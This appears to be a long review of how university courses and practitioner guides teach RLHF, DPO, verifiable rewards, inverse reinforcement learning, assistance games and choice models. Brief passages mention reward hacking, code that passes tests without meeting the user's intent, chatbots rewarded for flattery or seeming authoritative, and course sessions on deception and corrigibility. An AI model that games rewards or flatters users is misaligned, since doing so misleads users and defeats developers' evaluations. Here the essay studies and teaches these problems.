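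The lecturers warn students about human judgement in other ways. Sharma and Yang both write that human preferences are unreliable and that models of those preferences are even more so. Yang adds that developers reward chatbots for seeming authoritative and helpful whether or not they are right, and Sharma mentions flattery and too many emojis. These warnings are useful, but most treat raters as inaccurate measures of one correct score and don't question whether raters share such a score. Yang goes furthest beyond this, with slides in her last five minutes on the low-wage workers overseas who supply many of the labels, on annotators' biases, and on how a reward model scores an assistant that names different countries as its home.

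The evidence for DPO in these lectures doesn't test the assumption of a shared score either. Brunskill describes an experiment in which researchers used DPO and PPO to train a model to write positive film reviews. The comparisons were based on a sentiment classifier's scores, so they all reflected a single score. Yang shows that DPO does better than earlier methods at summarization, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both results support DPO as a way of optimizing a given preference, but they provide little evidence about how well it works when people want different things.

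### Rewards that a program can check

To deal with unreliable reward models, Sharma also suggests training on problems in mathematics, code and science whose answers a program can verify. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). He writes that such problems are "not easy to hack". That is more convincing for numerical answers than for code, which can pass tests without doing what the user wanted. He also tells students that not everything can be made verifiable.

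CS336 is the clearest sign of this shift in teaching. The spring 2024 schedule had two lectures titled "Alignment" (Stanford, 2024). For the last assignment, students annotated data for training a model to follow instructions, then implemented RLHF. The 2025 schedule had one lecture on imitation and RLHF and two on reinforcement learning (Stanford, 2025). The new last assignment was to train a model to reason about maths problems, and DPO was in an optional second part. The 2026 edition kept that assignment and gave RLHF and RLVR one lecture each.

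Students in CS336 can now complete all the required post-training homework without collecting or using any human comparisons. The lecture may partly make up for this. *CS336 Lecture 15*, a set of notes by someone outside the course staff, describes an exercise in which the class tried annotation and discussed why it is difficult.

The other courses have changed less, or differently. The spring 2024 schedule of CSE 599J1 at the University of Washington had four sessions on RLHF and none on verifiable rewards. The 2025 edition has three on RLHF, the one on robots and human feedback, and a new one on RLVR and reasoning. Jaques added the new subject without cutting much of the RLHF material, and moved RLHF from the seventh week to the first.

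Stanford's *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same sequence as the 2026 schedule, with one lecture each on reward learning, preference optimization and reasoning. Sharma gave the preference optimization lecture in both years.

In CS234, the time for preferences seems to have shrunk for other reasons. Stanford's *Lecture Materials* for spring 2024 lists a guest lecture on DPO by three of its inventors, Rafael Rafailov, Eric Mitchell and Sharma. By 2026, it was uncertain whether Brunskill would reach DPO. No session in the 2026 draft schedule has verifiable rewards in its title, so the time probably went to offline reinforcement learning, exploration or other subjects.

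Overall, the lectures now cover verifiable rewards alongside human preferences, and only CS336 has clearly reduced its time on human preferences to do so. Most of that change came between 2024 and 2025. Some slides are out of date, such as one in Yang's 2026 lecture stating that almost all open-source language models "just use DPO". That doesn't fit DeepSeek's R1, an open model trained largely on verifiable problems. The next slide introduces GRPO, a variant of PPO from DeepSeek's earlier work on mathematics.

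### Is one lecture enough?

Teachers have good reasons to keep the subject short. CS224R has 17 lectures, which also have to cover imitation, Q-learning, planning with learned models and robots, so a second lecture on preference optimization would displace one of these. Stanford estimates that CS336 students write at least ten times as much code as in most other AI classes. They need a DPO lecture to give them a loss they can implement correctly, and the derivation does so in a few lines. Students who already know policy gradients can follow the rest of RLHF quickly.

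Even CS329H has only two sessions on these algorithms, so a student in a broader course misses relatively little about them. The courses differ more in the material covered by CS329H's other sixteen sessions. Near the end of her lecture, Brunskill describes learning from human preferences as "a rich area intersecting social choice, computational economics and AI" and recommends CS329H, Koyejo's course, to interested students.

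Stanford University says the foundations of CS329H come from psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits), discrete choice, reinforcement learning, information retrieval and normative theory. But the short lecture draws almost entirely on reinforcement learning, which is mostly about maximizing a reward, not working out what people want. Students who go on to build systems would benefit most from learning the assumptions that the lecture skips, because they may have to collect comparisons themselves.

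Mistakes about those assumptions are also hard to notice. If the raters disagree or the comparisons cover too few answers, the code still runs and the loss still falls, whereas a student's sign error in the DPO loss soon makes the model visibly worse.

Most of these students don't need a full course, but 25 minutes on DPO should include its assumptions, which take little time to cover. A lecturer could write the score as r_i(y), with i for the rater, and ask the class which line of the derivation fails. The line that puts the score into the Bradley–Terry formula fails, because there is no longer a single score. The example with answer C would take one more slide.

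## Courses that start from robotics, alignment or human–computer interaction

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) places RLHF at the intersection of artificial intelligence and human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Most RLHF lectures barely cover the people involved. Other courses start with a robot that copies a person, the problem of giving a machine the right goal, or the people who use a chatbot, and get to comparisons from there.

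### From copying people to comparing outputs

Scott Niekum's alignment course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *CS 690S* (2026), doesn't reach RLHF until its twelfth meeting. It begins with behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy a person's actions, and spends a session on that method's limitations. It then covers reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, and spends three sessions on inferring goals from behaviour. Students have seen copying and hand-written rewards fail before they learn about comparisons, so comparisons look like one remedy among several. RLHF gets four sessions, including one on models of human preference.

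In two years, the course has moved some way from modelling people towards inspecting and securing models. In *CS 690*, Niekum (2024) called the earlier edition Human-Centric Machine Learning and listed bounded rationality and good practice in human studies among its topics. That edition had seven sessions on preferences and RLHF, one of them on improving the assumptions about how people choose. The newer edition has sessions on mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), unlearning, red teaming and deception instead.

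Students in both editions critique each reading, usually two per class, and complete programming assignments and a project. They could not use generative AI for any of this work in 2024, but in 2026 they can use it for everything except short in-class quizzes, which count for 20% of the grade. Niekum introduced the quizzes because he allows AI elsewhere.

Daniel Brown's course at the University of Utah, which ran in 2022 and 2023, is closer to robotics. In *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* (Brown, 2023), students read papers in assigned roles, such as peer reviewer, "archaeologist" or industry practitioner. This work and the discussions count for 30% of the grade. Teams of two to four also do three short homeworks on behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF. Two sessions cover RLHF for simulated robots and language models, with InstructGPT among the readings. Later weeks cover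 assistive robots that share control with a person, and how to choose good examples when teaching a machine.

Several courses outside the United States take a similar route:

- The University of Toronto's *CSC 2626* (2024), which Shkurti taught in an earlier edition, covers imitation, shared control and learning the costs that best explain a set of demonstrations.
- At the University of Alberta, Taylor (2023), in *CMPUT 656*, asks what changes in reinforcement learning when one of the agents is a human.
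- At the Technical University of Berlin, Toussaint (2024), in *Inverse RL*, goes from value alignment to inverse reinforcement learning to preferences in a single lecture.

Alignment courses are more recent than those on robot learning. In *About This Course*, the instructor of a winter 2024 alignment course believed it was only the fifth time a major university had taught the subject as a regular course. Some courses still start from robotics. Georgia Tech (2026) teaches interactive robot learning at the board, without slides, so that students help derive the main ideas.

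### Students as raters

In Diyi Yang's Human Centered LLMs at Stanford (CS329X), students supply the comparisons. For the first homework in autumn 2025, they annotated their own preferences and then personalized a language model to match. In *Learning from Human Preferences*, Yang told them to take the annotation seriously. Students the year before had a practical reason to do so, because the default course project used everyone's data, according to Yang's *Preference Tuning & Alignment*.

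The second homework asked for a model that writes emails in the student's style. SALT-NLP's *CS329X HW2* (2025), from Yang's research group, set out four methods: writing a prompt, fine-tuning on synthetic examples, reinforcement learning from an AI model's scores, and DITTO, which learns from a few samples of a person's writing. DITTO was optional for students taking the course for three units. Students who have written thousands of emails can tell at once whether the results sound like them, which a hired rater could not do.

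Yang covers familiar mathematics, allotting 15 minutes each to RLHF and DPO and using the same earthquake summaries as in CS224N. Stanford University's 2024 reading list includes the InstructGPT and DPO papers, along with work on collecting principles for AI systems from the public and on differences between cultures. In the 2025 lecture after the one on RLHF, Yang asked whose values a model learns and ended with a debate, in which students voted before and after two sides argued for ten minutes.

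CS329X has since shifted towards how people use AI systems. The tentative schedule from Stanford University (2026) has one session on learning from preferences, down from two in 2024, and five on interaction or collaboration between people and AI.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. A robot that has inferred the reward behind a person's behaviour is more likely to act sensibly in a place where it has never observed anyone act.

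Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, if every action scores zero, anything a person does is optimal. Ng and Russell pointed this out in "Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning" (2000), whose introduction Brown assigns. One response is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of his second homework. It gives each candidate reward a probability and assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the action with the higher score.

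Suppose a robot watches a woman walk from a door to a desk. She can take a 4-metre route across a rug or a 6-metre route that goes round the rug and past a window, and she takes the longer one. The robot considers three possible goals, all equally likely at first: she wants only a short walk, she also wants to protect the rug, or she also wants to enjoy the view. Each metre subtracts 1 point under all three goals. Crossing the rug subtracts 5 more under the second, and passing the window adds 5 under the third. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that she takes the long route under each goal.

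| Her goal | Short route | Long route | Chance of the long route | Robot's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only save distance | −4 | −6 | 12% | 6% |
| Protect the rug | −9 | −6 | 95% | 47% |
| Enjoy the view | −4 | −1 | 95% | 47% |

If she takes the long route again, the probability that she only wants to save distance falls below 1%. The other two goals stay equally likely however often the robot watches her, because the long route scores 3 points higher under both. This does no harm in this room, but it matters when the robot has to carry something across a room with a rug and no window.

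Both Niekum and Brown also teach maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The method finds the most random pattern of behaviour that matches certain averages in the demonstrations, such as how often the person crosses a rug. It gives a single prediction of what she will do between this door and this desk, but it doesn't show which goal she has either, since both goals lead to the same prediction.

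### Feedback as a choice from a set

A person can also push a robot's arm, switch it off or compare two of its plans. Jeon, Milli and Dragan showed in "Reward-rational (implicit) choice" (2020), another of Brown's readings, that one formula can cover all of these. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options:

P(option) = e^(score of the option) / sum of e^(score) over all options in the set

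Their version also includes a number for how reliably the person picks high scores, set to 1 here. With two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, the set contains everything the person could have done. For a correction, it contains the movements that would have followed each possible push, or no push. For an off switch, it contains only carrying on and stopping. An instruction such as "keep off the rug" gets the average score of the routes it allows.

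Every kind of feedback depends on the same scores, so a robot can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities. It can also learn from which kind a person chooses. Someone who could have switched the robot off but only nudged it probably thinks it was doing nearly the right thing.

DITTO, the method from the CS329X homework, does something similar with text by treating the user's own writing as preferred to whatever the model produces, which turns a handful of demonstrations into many comparisons. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a report that grew out of the course, DITTO needs fewer than ten samples and improved win rates by an average of 19% over prompting with examples and ordinary fine-tuning. Yang helped invent DITTO and is an author of the report, so this is not an independent assessment.

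The robot's inference from a choice depends on which options it assumes the person had, and that assumption may be wrong. Suppose there is a third route from the door to the desk, 5 metres long, which crosses the rug and passes the window. Someone who enjoys the view would usually take this route, because it scores 0 for her and the long route scores −1. If she takes the long route, the probability that she wants to protect the rug rises to 72%, and the probability that she enjoys the view falls to 21%. But if she doesn't know about the third route, her choice is no evidence that she doesn't enjoy the view, and the robot has drawn the wrong conclusion even though its observations were correct.

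An underrated advantage of comparisons is that developers know which options the rater chose between, because both appear on the screen, whereas with a demonstration they have to guess what the alternatives were.

### When the machine should ask first

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes the person, whereas in an assistance game both act and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Niekum covers assistance games in a session on cooperation and corrigibility (a machine's readiness to accept correction), and CS329H also has a session on them. *Benefits and Shortcomings of Assistance*, a University of Cambridge talk announcement, describes the person as part of the machine's environment and the true reward as a hidden variable in that environment.

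The robot that has watched the woman many times assigns a 50% probability to her wanting to protect the rug. It now has to make a delivery in the room with no window. Going straight across the rug takes 4 metres and going round takes 6. The robot can also ask her whether she minds, but it loses 0.5 points for the interruption.

| Robot's plan | She minds | She doesn't mind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
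| Go straight across | −9 | −4 | −6.5 |
| Go round | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Ask, then take the better route | −6.5 | −4.5 | −5.5 |

Asking is the best plan. The robot asks because the answer could change what it does, and the average benefit of that change outweighs the harm of the interruption. It has no built-in politeness or caution. If it were already 90% sure that she minds, it would go round without asking. With these numbers, asking is the best plan only if the probability that she minds is between 17% and 75%.

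Asking helps less when her answer is less reliable. If she were right only 90% of the time, asking would average −5.75 and still be the best plan. At 80%, it would average −6, the same as going round.

She can also help by teaching the robot. Suppose the robot can't ask, and she doesn't mind about the rug but enjoys the view. The robot then goes round on every delivery, and she loses 2 points each time. Back in the first room, she could deliberately walk across the rug while the robot watches. She would lose 3 points by missing the view, but would come out ahead from the second delivery. A robot that took this for an ordinary walk would learn nothing about which of the two goals she has, since the walk is equally unlikely under both. A robot that knew she might be teaching would conclude that she doesn't mind, because a person who did would have no reason to send that message. The University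 of Cambridge's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, another talk announcement, states more generally that interaction produces more effective teaching than passive observation.

In standard RLHF, by contrast, the policy learns to ask clarifying questions only if the reward model scores them highly. The objective does not make it ask more often when the reward model's estimates are less certain.

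Assistance games have a serious weakness of their own. A robot that puts the chance that she minds at 10% will cross the rug without asking, and if she does mind, she loses 3 points compared with going round. If the designers never thought of rugs, the robot gives her minding a probability of zero, and no walk or nudge will change that. Uncertainty therefore protects the person only from mistakes that the designers allowed for. The calculation also gets much harder with a realistic number of goals, and a chatbot's users have a great many.

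### Labeller, teacher, partner, user

These courses give students different ideas of the human's role. *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice* (Zhao, 2026), part of a Brandeis University course on annotation, includes half an hour on the quality of preference data and live demonstrations of bias towards longer answers and towards one position on the screen. Students who think of people as a source of labels learn to check those labels, as anyone training a reward model must, but they are less likely to ask what the labeller was trying to achieve or whether a comparison was the right thing to request.

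Brown's sessions on teaching correct some of this. A good teacher picks examples that rule out wrong goals, so ten well-chosen demonstrations can be more useful than a hundred typical ones. But the teacher needs to know both the goal and roughly what the machine has already learned. Most people who choose between two chatbot answers know very little about what the chatbot has learned, and they may not be trying to teach it anything.

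The partner in an assistance game is the most useful of these ideas for a student who designs systems, because the machine's uncertainty affects its behaviour. Its main fault is that both players have the same reward by definition. The game leaves out third parties such as a chatbot's developer, who may profit from an answer that keeps the user talking. Ziems and colleagues note that managers and clients, who have power over annotators, often decide which values the labels should reflect.

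CS329X focuses the most on who gains and who loses. In *Intro to Human Centered LLMs*, Yang asks who the human in the course's title is, and the class report's answer includes people who never use the system. If a doctor uses a language model to write clinical notes, the patient has a stake in the result but supplies no comparisons. Students who start from stakeholders will notice the patient, whereas the formulas above leave her out unless someone adds her. They get less help with defining a reward, since a list of stakeholders doesn't determine one.

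The first homework is also limited because each student is the rater, the developer and the user, so the labels come from someone who cares about the outcome and knows exactly what she meant. Paid raters usually judge answers meant for other people. An instructor could show the difference by having each student train a model on a classmate's labels and then use it.

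## Practitioner guides: the RLHF Book and others

Practitioner guides cover the choices of software, settings and source of comparisons that students still have to make if they want to train a model after one of these courses. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, often called the RLHF Book, is the guide most like a university textbook, and it includes a chapter on what preferences are.

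### From website to printed book

Lambert bought the web address in May 2024 and drafted the first chapters that August. According to *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, the launch post in his newsletter Interconnects, he wanted to explain methods he could find nothing about online. One was rejection sampling, in which developers generate several answers to a prompt, keep the ones the reward model scores highest, and train the language model to imitate them. Another was character training, which shapes a chatbot's personality.

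He published chapters of the RLHF Book long before they were finished. An early draft on preferences, *The Basics of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has headings such as "Steering preferences" with no text under them. He finished a first full version of the book in April 2025 and posted it to the preprint server arXiv that month. In June he expanded the material on reasoning and verifiable rewards, and in July he added a chapter on models that use tools. He reorganized the chapters in January 2026 to match the edition that the technical publisher Manning was preparing, and put lecture videos online in March.

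Manning's edition of Lambert's book came out in summer 2026 and has 312 pages. At the last possible moment, Lambert added a section on on-policy distillation, in which a model generates answers and learns from a stronger model's judgements of them. He admits the title is a little outdated, since the book now covers post-training in general.

The web edition is still free. Lambert released the version of 12 August 2026 under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes, provided they credit him and share the result on the same terms. An instructor can therefore rewrite a chapter for a class without asking his permission.

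### A quarter of the book on reinforcement learning

The book opens with three chapters of history and overview. The next six cover training methods: imitating good answers, reward models, reinforcement learning, reasoning models, DPO and rejection sampling. Chapters 10 to 12 are about preferences, preference data and synthetic data. Later topics include over-optimization (optimizing a policy too far against a flawed score), regularization (ways to limit that), evaluation, and character training.

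Lambert estimates that the book is "about 25% RL" by word or page count, which would be about 78 printed pages. That figure probably excludes DPO and rejection sampling, so the total share on optimization methods must be larger. Even so, the three full chapters on preferences and data cover far more than a single RLHF lecture can.

The accompanying course lasts about 12 hours, and the code comes with suggested exercises. Lambert says the book suits someone with a bachelor's degree in computer science and isn't for beginners.

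### Open research more than industry

ManningBooks promises "a true industry insider's perspective" in *The RLHF Book (Manning)*, the publisher's announcement on a programming forum. Lambert's career fits that description only loosely. He writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he joined the company Hugging Face in May 2022, wrote a popular blog post on RLHF after ChatGPT's release, and then formed a team there. In October 2023 he moved to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, where he worked on the Tülu and Olmo models. Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as the finished models.

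He has since left Ai2. PlayPodcasts lists the audio version of his farewell under 2 June 2026, so he was between jobs or starting a new one when the book came out. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes him in an undated biography, *Nathan Lambert*, as the founder of an unannounced AI laboratory.

In the preface on Manning's site, he writes that he is constantly shocked by how little information about training such models is public. Because he works on open models, he can describe their recipes in full and readers can rerun them. But he wrote in his farewell that fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind the leading laboratories as they have ever been. Readers learn how a capable open laboratory trains models, which may differ from how OpenAI or Anthropic does it today.

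### Can one number hold a preference?

Chapter 10, on the nature of preferences, builds on *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023). As Lambert presents it in his lecture, the chapter's main argument is that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable, although they are different things. Costs come from control engineering and are physical quantities, such as the fuel a rocket burns. Rewards come from psychology, and reinforcement learning turned them into a number to maximize. Preferences belong to people, and they change.

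The differences matter because the mathematics of reinforcement learning guarantees good results only under certain conditions, including a fixed reward with a known formula. A reward model is a noisy estimate that developers may retrain. They can still use the algorithms with it, but the guarantees no longer apply.

Lambert traces the idea of putting a number on what people want back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, whose authors advised weighing each good or evil by its probability. The modern version is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It has four conditions:

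- Completeness: given any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some third option is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.

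If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, each outcome can be given a score so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. Lambert says that RLHF relies on this result to justify a single score, but that essentially none of the conditions hold in practice. He argues that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and presentation, can form cycles when the options are complex, and have many dimensions.

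These reasons vary in strength. A single score can still represent preferences that have many dimensions. Someone looking for a flat may care about rent, size and noise, and can rank flats consistently by giving each quality a fixed weight. Preference drift is a problem for anyone who trains on old labels, but a person whose tastes change may still have consistent preferences on any given day.

A single score per answer cannot represent circular preferences. Suppose a rater prefers whichever of two answers is better on at least two of three qualities. From best to worst, the answers rank A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity, and C, A, B for brevity. The rater then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no three scores can reproduce. If the dataset compares each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for choices that the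 rater makes every time.

Preferences that depend on presentation cause a similar problem. If a rater prefers A when it appears first and B when B appears first, a score that depends only on the text must get one of the two choices wrong. Lambert raises a deeper problem, citing the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she didn't, and it isn't obvious which preference a score should reflect.

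Even if every rater were perfectly consistent, another gap would remain between the theorem and RLHF. The training objective rewards a high average score, so a policy whose answers score 2 half the time and 0 half the time counts the same as one whose answers always score 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could justify averaging because they derived their scores from choices between gambles. In RLHF, raters compare two finished answers, and the Bradley–Terry model derives scores from how often one beats the other. These comparisons don't show whether people would accept a gamble between a 2 and a 0 in place of a certain 1. The developer of a medical chatbot might well prefer steady answers to a mixture of excellent and dangerous ones.

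One stated theme of Manning's printed chapter *The Nature of Preferences* is why RLHF will never be fully solved. That is a fair conclusion if solving it means finding the one correct score for every answer. But a developer can't use it to judge how much harm a particular violation does, and a reward model that misses some circular preferences can still be useful. Lambert had earlier asked in an Interconnects post for a review paper connecting the scattered research on preferences in psychology, cognitive science and human–computer interaction. The chapter partly meets that request, though it covers more history than measurement.

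### Buying comparisons

The introduction to the book's third part, Manning's *Data and preferences*, describes RLHF as "fundamentally a data problem", because a model's behaviour can be no better than the preferences it learns from. Chapter 11 is about how to get those preferences. Lambert's lecture shows five interfaces:

| Interface | What the person does | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
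| Anthropic's early research tool | Reads the whole conversation and marks a preference on a scale | A comparison with a strength |
| ChatGPT, shown to ordinary users | Picks one of two answers side by side | A comparison by someone who asked the question |
| Chatbot Arena, a public website for ranking models | Picks an answer or declares a tie | A comparison or a tie |
| Ai2's demonstrations | Votes one answer up or down | One judgement, with no rival answer |
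| Image generators | Picks one of several pictures | One winner and several losers |

Up-or-down votes are the easiest feedback to collect, but they don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, which needs two answers to the same prompt. Developers can train on them with Kahneman–Tversky optimization instead. Lambert also mentions marking individual words as good or bad and writing criticism in ordinary language. These give more information per answer but take more work, and he says developers seldom use them extensively.

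The rating scale also affects the scores. Anthropic's eight-point scale has no middle, so a rater who sees no difference still has to choose a side, while a five-point scale allows a tie. Suppose 100 raters compare A and B, and 60 see no difference, 30 prefer A and 10 prefer B. If the scale allows ties and the developers discard them, A wins 75% of the remaining comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model puts its score 1.10 above B's. If the scale forces a choice and the undecided raters split evenly, A wins 60%, and the gap is 0.41. The same opinions therefore produce a gap almost three times as large when ties are allowed and discarded.

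A program can label some comparisons without a human rater. To teach a model to follow formatting instructions, for example, developers can ask for a description of the ocean in lower case, then ask again without that condition. The program marks the answer with no capital letters as preferred. Lambert reports that in narrow areas like this, such pairs can work better than pairs judged for general quality.

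For everything else, developers usually go to a data vendor. Lambert describes a typical contract as costing about $500,000 and arriving in several batches. The buyer and vendor refine the goals and method during the first batches, and the buyer throws away much of that early data. Vendors have limited capacity and favour well-known customers with large budgets. Lambert also warns that a team needs a working training recipe before it buys anything, since otherwise it can't use the data.

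The two sides also agree on detailed instructions for the raters, which outsiders rarely see. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered the document and hosts a copy. It has pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are, and is a good starting point for readers who want to know what "better" meant to the people who trained InstructGPT.

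University courses rarely cover this, probably because few of their students will sign a contract that large. Zhao's annotation lecture at Brandeis comes closest, but its agenda doesn't include vendors or budgets.

Lambert doesn't publish the contracts behind his figures, and he notes that such contracts often restrict the release of the data. Readers therefore have to rely on his experience, which includes buying human-written data for Hugging Face. The $500,000 figure is best read as a rough guide to the scale of the expense, and he says that larger contracts vary a great deal.

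### Documentation and training diaries

Other guides focus more on code. Hugging Face maintains TRL, a free library for post-training, and many developers first run DPO by following its documentation. A user supplies a dataset of comparisons, picks a model, and starts training with a few lines of Python. β defaults to 0.1. Hugging Face's free *smol course* teaches the same steps on models small enough for modest hardware.

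The documentation contains more theory than its format suggests. In 2025 it listed more than ten alternatives to the standard DPO loss, each with a brief explanation and a paper reference. DPO keeps lowering the probability of an answer that loses every comparison. One of the alternatives, identity preference optimization (IPO), stops when the policy's odds in favour of the winner, A, are e^(1/(2β)) times the reference policy's odds. With β = 0.5 and two answers that start out equally likely, the policy settles at 73% for A even when every rater prefers A. IPO also responds less strongly to real majorities. With the same settings, if 73 of 100 raters prefer A, IPO settles at 61% and DPO at 88%.

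TRL can also use the strength of a preference, which most training discards. Meta's researchers did this for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the difference between the two responses' scores before computing the loss. With a margin of 1, a pair whose preferred response scores 1 point higher has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training pushes the scores further apart. This lets a developer who has paid for ratings on an eight-point scale use more of the information in them. The documentation explains how to switch the margin on, but not whether a rater's "much better" is worth 1 point or 3.

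*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face built SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, including a bug that made the team restart the main training run after about a trillion tokens. Papers seldom report such mistakes, and reading about them can save a team planning its own run a lot of money.

For some of its preference data, the SmolLM3 team used answers from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as the winners and answers from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, as the losers, without any person judging them. This method costs little and usually picks the better answer, but it labels the pair wrongly whenever the small model is right and the large one is wrong. It also trains the new model to resemble Qwen3-32B, whether or not people would prefer that model's answers. Students who know DPO only as a way to learn human preferences might not expect it to be used on data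 that contains no human judgments.

### What each kind of text is for

Guides have to keep up with practice. Lambert estimates that research now takes three to nine months to reach a leading model, and a printed book can easily take longer to produce. He added the sections on verifiable rewards to his web edition within months of the first reasoning models. Frequent revision is inconvenient for teachers, because a reading list that cites a chapter by number may be wrong a year later. Lambert at least redirected the old web addresses when he moved his chapters.

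Textbooks change more slowly because their main results don't go out of date. The derivation of DPO, for example, will still be correct after people stop using the method. A proof also makes its conditions explicit, so a reader can work out what will go wrong when one of them fails. The guides are less explicit about conditions. Lambert's list of reasons why preferences don't fit a single score mixes problems that rule out such a score with problems that only make it harder to learn. The TRL documentation presents alternatives to DPO as options in a table, and a reader who doesn't know what each one assumes may try several and keep whichever does best on a benchmark.

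The two kinds overlap. Stanford's textbook has code in every chapter, and Lambert derives his algorithms in detail. Both books began as free web texts. Lambert was a guest lecturer in CS329H in 2023, and in a 2024 paper he and his co-authors argued that developers should use voting theory to combine human feedback. In the closing chapter of Stanford's textbook, Truong, Haupt and Koyejo recommend more research on written feedback, partial rankings and rating scales, which are much the same alternatives to pairwise comparison that Lambert describes. They note that ratings show how much better an answer is but are hard to calibrate, since one rater's 4 may be another's 3.

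Neither kind of text can show whether a commercial model's behavior matches the instructions its raters were given. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but Lambert points out that outsiders can't trace how such a document affects the raters' choices and, through them, the finished model. Tracing this would require the raters' instructions, their comparisons and the model, and companies rarely release the first two.

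## Choice models: what a comparison is assumed to reveal

Nearly all the courses and guides described so far use the Bradley–Terry formula, but few explain that it comes from the theory of choice in psychology and economics. In *Human Preference Models*, an undated set of CS329H slides, Koyejo mentions research on food preferences in the 1920s and the economist Daniel McFadden, who predicted demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's BART trains before the system was built.

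### A score plus noise

Economists call the score of an option its utility, and Koyejo tells students to read it as the reward in reinforcement learning. Nobody can observe a utility directly. If everyone had the same utilities and always picked the option with the higher one, all raters would agree about every pair. They don't, so the random utility model adds noise to each score:

total for A = a + noise for A

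The score a is fixed, while the noise is different for every option and every choice. The person picks the option with the highest sum of score and noise.

The *Glossary* in Stanford's CS329H textbook describes the noise as "unobserved factors". If one rater judges the same pair twice, the noise may be her mood or which sentence she happened to notice. Across many raters it may be differences in taste, though the formula is the same. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dinner recipes, where each recipe has a general appeal and each person adds their own likes and dislikes.

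The noise also sets the unit of utility. Suppose careful raters pick A over B 88% of the time, which implies a utility gap of 2. Raters who like A just as much but judge twice as noisily pick A 73% of the time, which implies a gap of 1. Koyejo therefore tells students to rescale utilities before comparing them across datasets.

### Two routes to the same formula

Getting probabilities from this model requires choosing a distribution for the noise. One option is the Gumbel distribution, also called the extreme value distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that Gumbel noise falls below t is exp(−e^(−t)).

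Suppose A's noise is t. Then A wins if B's noise is below t + a − b, which has probability exp(−e^(−t) × e^(−(a − b))). The density of A's noise at t is e^(−t) × exp(−e^(−t)). Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible t gives

P(A preferred to B) = ∫ e^(−t) × exp(−e^(−t) × (1 + e^(−(a − b)))) dt

Now write s for e^(−t). The integral becomes

∫ exp(−s × (1 + e^(−(a − b)))) ds, for s from 0 to infinity

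which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))). This is the Bradley–Terry formula.

A race between alarm clocks gives the same result with less calculus. Let each option have a clock that rings at time e^(−total), so the option with the highest total rings first. With Gumbel noise, the ringing times follow the same law as radioactive decay, and A's clock has a rate of e^a. The chance that A rings first is its share of all the rates. The same reasoning works for any number of options:

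P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c + …)

Economists call this the multinomial logit model, or logit for short.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without any noise. He started from an axiom about the probabilities themselves: the odds between two options are the same whatever else is on offer. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The proof takes one option, R, as a yardstick. Let w(A) be the odds of choosing A over R when there is nothing else to choose, so that w(R) is 1. By the axiom, in any larger set that includes R,

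P(A) = w(A) × P(R)

The probabilities in the set add up to 1, so P(R) is 1 divided by the sum of all the w's, and P(A) is w(A) divided by that sum. If the score of A is the logarithm of w(A), this is the logit formula. The formula also holds for a set without R, since adding R wouldn't change the odds between the other options. The proof only requires that no option has zero probability.

Anyone who uses the logit formula for choices from sets of every size must therefore accept IIA.

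In its conclusion, Stanford's textbook mistakenly describes the Bradley–Terry model as "introduced in 1952 for ranking chess players". Stanford's slides for Chapter 2 correctly give the title of the 1952 paper as "Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs". In an incomplete block design, each judge assesses only some of the items, such as two of ten wines at a tasting. RLHF resembles this more than it resembles chess, since each rater sees only a few of the outputs. The chess reference probably comes from the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who proposed the same formula for chess tournaments in 1929, or from the later Elo ratings. Koyejo's slides also mistakenly list "Conditional logit analysis of qualitative choice behavior" as Luce's work of 1959, but McFadden wrote it in the 1970s.

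### Thurstone, Plackett–Luce and Rasch

Three other models look much like Bradley–Terry, and students often meet them together.

| Model | Data | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | One of two options wins | Independent Gumbel noise on each score |
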